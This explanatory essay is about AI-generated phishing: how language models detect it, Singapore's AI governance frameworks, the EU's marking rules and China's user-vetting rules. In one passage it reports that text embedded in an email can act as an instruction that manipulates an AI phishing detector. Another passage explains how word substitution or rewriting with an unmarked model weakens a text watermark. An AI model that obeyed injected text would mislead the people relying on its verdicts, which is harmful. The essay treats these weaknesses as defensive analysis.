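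Models found more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. Asking about suspicion caused no extra false alarms with Claude, but it led Mistral's model to flag many legitimate emails. Claude was less accurate at judging whether AI had written an email than at judging whether the email was suspicious. It recognised text from older models more easily than text from newer ones.

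Other researchers have found similar strengths and some new weaknesses. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy above 90% for three leading models, but also that attackers could manipulate them, for example with text in the email that the model treats as an instruction. GLTR was never open to this kind of attack because it doesn't interpret an email's meaning. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two models on a set of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 variants. The models detected phishing well without special training, but the results depended on whether they were given metadata, and they had trouble separating spam from wanted mail.

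These weaknesses are a reason to add such models to existing filters rather than replace the filters with them. Existing filters alone are clearly not enough. When Heiding and colleagues piloted their trial, commercial spam filters blocked several of the generic phishing emails but none of the AI-written ones. Cloudflare, which sells email security, uses language models to find the kinds of phishing that its filters miss, and then improves the filters. It reports that fewer malicious sales emails now reach inboxes, although this is the company's account of its own product.

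Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening a thousand emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus. On their most pessimistic assumption about how often a click leads to a loss, GPT-5 would pay for itself if at least 0.69% of emails were phishing, and Claude Opus if at least 1.12% were. They cite an estimate that about 1% are. The calculation uses detection rates from the 2024 tests, so it is only a rough guide to what these newer models would save.

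Intent is still hard to judge from the wording alone, as with the GovTech team's polite email about a privacy assessment. The target's employer has an advantage over the AI provider because it knows which addresses its HR department uses, whether the sender has written before and where the link leads. A model given this information is much more likely to catch the email than one given only the text. But an email from a hijacked HR account will pass most of those checks. For suspicious emails, the models in Heiding and colleagues' tests often recommended confirming the request through another channel. A phone call to HR would expose even a well-written email from a hijacked account.

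## What can governance frameworks do about malicious users?

Governance frameworks can do little about malicious users directly, because they guide organisations that already want to behave well. They can help indirectly if they get AI suppliers to vet customers, monitor use and keep records. The Singapore framework that the GovTech team recommended was voluntary and excluded criminal misuse. The EU and China have since introduced binding rules. The EU's main rule on AI-written text would expose very little phishing, while China's rules are closer to what the team wanted.

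### Singapore's 2020 framework

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) launched the second edition of its framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2020. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI at scale, such as a lender that uses it to process loan applications. PDPC did not intend it for companies whose office software happens to gain an AI feature in an update. The advice covers four areas:

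- Internal governance: who in the organisation answers for its AI, and how it manages the risks.
- Human involvement: how much control people keep over decisions that AI helps to make.
- Operations management: the quality of the data, and the testing and documentation of models.
- Communication with stakeholders: what the organisation tells customers and others about its AI, and how they can challenge a decision.

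PDPC describes three arrangements for human involvement. A doctor who considers an AI system's suggestions and then makes the diagnosis is "in the loop". Someone who supervises a system and can take over is "over the loop", and a system that acts alone leaves people "out of the loop". An organisation chooses between them by estimating how likely and how severe harm would be. An online shop can let AI recommend groceries unsupervised, since the worst likely result is a bad suggestion.

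All of this concerns mistakes that an organisation might make about the people it deals with. PDPC listed "AI technologies falling into hands of wrong people" among the issues that the framework does not focus on, and suggested that others could explore these issues separately. The GovTech team was therefore applying the framework to a problem that PDPC had knowingly left out.

### How the team adapted it

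Lim and colleagues used the framework to make separate recommendations for users and suppliers of AI. Red teams, as users, should keep a human in the loop and tell their clients that they use AI. Suppliers should enforce acceptable-use policies and ensure that use of their services can be traced and audited. Both should assign clear responsibility for ethics and work through the self-assessment guide that accompanies the framework.

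This is sensible advice for a red team. A person who checks each email can catch drafts that are cruel, target the wrong employee or set an impossible deadline. Telling the client about the AI does not spoil the test, as long as nobody warns the employees who will receive the emails. PDPC allows for this, since it advises organisations to give each group the information it needs.

When the team turned the same ideas against criminals, it had to stretch their meaning.

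| Term | Meaning in PDPC's framework | Meaning needed to prevent phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person makes the final decision | An honest person makes the final decision |
| Traceability | Records explain how a model reached a decision | Records show who used the model and for what |
| Auditability | Assessors can examine the algorithms, data and design | Investigators can examine what customers did |
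| Acceptable-use policy | Users must not corrupt or disrupt the system | Users must not harm other people with it |

Human involvement does not protect against misuse when the human is the attacker. The people who edited the GovTech team's emails made them more convincing, and a criminal could do the same.

Traceability is easier to apply to malicious users. PDPC suggests that organisations build audit trails and, for some products, record all the input data. A supplier that did this for a text generator would have a copy of every prompt, which could help an investigator. But a supplier could also follow PDPC's advice closely by documenting its training data, without ever asking who its customers were.

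### Why voluntary rules are not enough

Phishing is already a crime in Singapore, and someone willing to commit it will not adopt voluntary guidance on fairness. The framework could reach that person only through a supplier, but it was not written mainly for suppliers. It mostly describes them as companies that a deploying organisation should question about training data, model selection and bias.

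The commercial argument for shared rules is still good. Vetting costs a supplier money and makes honest customers wait. If one company takes months to review applicants and a rival offers instant access, honest customers may move to the rival along with the criminals. The careful company then loses business without preventing much phishing. A rule that applies to every supplier removes this disadvantage.

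A voluntary framework cannot force suppliers to check their customers, because the suppliers that gain most from lax checks can ignore it. PDPC's framework also sets no minimum standard for these checks and provides no inspections or penalties. Business customers could apply some pressure by refusing to buy from careless suppliers. However, the questions PDPC gives them concern the product they are buying, and a bank, for example, has little reason to ask who else uses the same text generator.

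Competition can weaken even companies' formal commitments. In July 2026, signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with the European Commission's AI Office. These clauses would let a company consider deploying an unsafe model if its competitors were already doing so. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the office would accept this only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and safeguards. The clauses concern much greater dangers than phishing, but a company that is careful about phishing faces the same temptation to match less careful competitors.

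### GPT-2's staged release

The GovTech team also held up OpenAI's voluntary staged release of GPT-2 as a model for suppliers. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions because it was worried about misuse, such as spam and phishing. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

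The delay gave researchers time to study smaller versions before the full model was available, and Gehrmann and colleagues published GLTR during this period. It is harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, since criminals may have had little interest in GPT-2 anyway. OpenAI also lost control of the timing when two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model in August 2019, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

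Staged release suits AIaaS better than a downloadable model like GPT-2, because a company can withdraw access to a rented model but cannot take back files it has published. In either case, the benefit lasts only until a rival offers something comparable with fewer restrictions, which may be why the team also said governments could require vetting by law.

### What Singapore has added

Singapore has published several more documents on AI, including Technical Reference 99:2021. Lim joined the industry-led committee that published it, according to his CS Hub biography, which does not describe his contribution. The catalogue entry for the Information Technology Standards Committee's *Artificial intelligence (AI) security* (2021) describes 21 pages of guidance to help managers understand security risks when designing an AI system.

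The document covers attacks on AI rather than attacks made with it, which were the subject of the phishing research. Its four case studies are content filters, credit scoring, medical diagnosis and malware detection, according to NTU, the Singapore university whose researchers led the work. Such guidance might help a company protect an AI phishing filter from manipulation, but it would not stop anyone from writing a phishing email. The document also does not appear to be a response to the GovTech team's findings. It took a year to develop and is dated 2021, so work on it almost certainly began before the August talk. Later guidelines, described in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), also deal with protecting AI systems from attack.

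Singapore came closer to the team's concern with a framework for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) lists misuse among the risks that the technology has reinforced, and recommends filters that detect unsafe prompts, such as those involving malicious code. But these filters would probably have let through the GovTech team's request for an email from an HR department, because the request contained nothing obviously unsafe.

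The 2024 framework covers users' duties in a footnote, which gives obeying the terms of use as an example. Its accountability section mainly aims to make developers and other companies responsible to end-users. In a phishing attack, the end-user of the model is the criminal. The victim may never have used the supplier's service, so most of these protections do not apply. The advice on reporting incidents could help if a phishing campaign counted as an incident, but the framework does not settle the threshold for formal reporting.

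Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the newest framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. It warns of mistaken, unauthorised and unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to other systems, which can happen when an agent malfunctions or an outsider manipulates it. Neither is the case when an agent finds targets and sends them phishing emails on a criminal's orders, because it is working as its user intended.

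IMDA also recommends managing agents' identities and access so that their actions can be traced. This could help an employer find out whose agent sent a suspicious email, but a criminal running an agent has no reason to keep honest records. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA updated the framework in May 2026, adding best practices and case studies on topics including multi-agent systems and third-party agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

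### The EU's rules on marking AI text

In 2021, the GovTech team also cited a disclosure duty in the AI Act that the European Commission had proposed that April. People who used AI to create deepfakes would have had to say so. But the duty covered only images, audio and video, so it would not have applied to the text of an email.

The final Act does cover text, in two parts of Article 50:

- Providers of AI systems that generate text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty does not apply where a system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user wrote.
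- Organisations that use AI to write text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The second duty does not cover private emails. The Commission has also explained that companies don't have to label everything they write with AI, according to *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze automat textele realizate cu AI* in the Romanian outlet Capital. Any mark in a phishing email would therefore have to come from the AI provider.

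News reports give two dates for the start of these duties. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, gives 2 August 2026, and Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, reported the next day that Article 50 was in force. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December. The difference probably comes from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that delayed some of the Act's requirements (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The Commission's original proposal gave systems already on the market extra time to comply with the marking duty, so December is probably their deadline. Both dates have now passed. Unlike Singapore's frameworks, the Act has penalties, and a breach of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

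According to Uuk, Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text. One common way to mark text is a statistical watermark, which slightly changes how a model chooses its words. Suppose a secret key splits the possible tokens in half at each step, and the model chooses from the favoured half 65% of the time. A 100-token email would contain about 65 favoured tokens, compared with about 50 in an unmarked email. About 0.2% of unmarked emails would reach 65 by chance.

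If someone then replaced half the words, the count would fall to 57 or 58, a level that between 7% and 10% of unmarked emails would also reach. An attacker could also use a model without a watermark to rewrite the whole email, or to write it in the first place. AI Verify Foundation warned that malicious actors would find ways around marking tools or use them to make content seem authentic. If people came to expect marks on AI text, an unmarked phishing email might look more trustworthy.

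Even a watermark that nobody could remove would show only that AI wrote a message, not whether the message was phishing. A perfect authorship detector would have the same weakness. The exemption for standard editing leaves another gap because, according to Columbia Engineering, attackers mostly use AI to correct their language.

Marking AI-generated text may be more useful to the provider than to the recipient of an email. If a victim reports a phishing email, the provider could use the watermark to check whether its model wrote the text, then search its records for the account that generated it. This would support the traceability the GovTech team wanted, but only if the provider had kept those records and the email was long enough to test.

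### Laws that require vetting or monitoring

The AI Act does not impose a general duty on AI providers to verify their customers' identities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers. Uuk reports that, according to the AI Office, monitoring a model after release can include analysing how people use it. A developer could probably do this without looking for ordinary email fraud.

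China requires AI services to verify and monitor their users. Its Deep Synthesis Regulations, which AI Verify Foundation cites for their rule on watermarks, took effect in January 2023 and cover text as well as images and sound. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, and Article 10 requires them to review what users enter and what the system produces. Since August 2023, further rules have required a provider that finds someone using generative AI for illegal activity to act against the user, keep records and report the case to the authorities.

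These duties are close to the legal vetting that the GovTech team had in mind, and they reduce the problem of undercutting, since no supplier in China can lawfully attract customers by skipping the checks. The duties do not stop people in China from using foreign services. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles in Anthropic's report reached Claude through resellers. Criminals can also register with someone else's phone number, and Chinese developers publish open-weight models that anyone can run without an identity check.

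The Chinese rules also have a serious drawback, because providers must look for fraud and for other content the government prohibits, including political content. A government concerned only with fraud could require much less, such as a verified payment method for heavy users, records that providers delete after a fixed period, and a prompt response when a victim's employer reports a phishing email. Requiring a response to reports would place little burden on honest customers, because the provider would examine an account only after a complaint.
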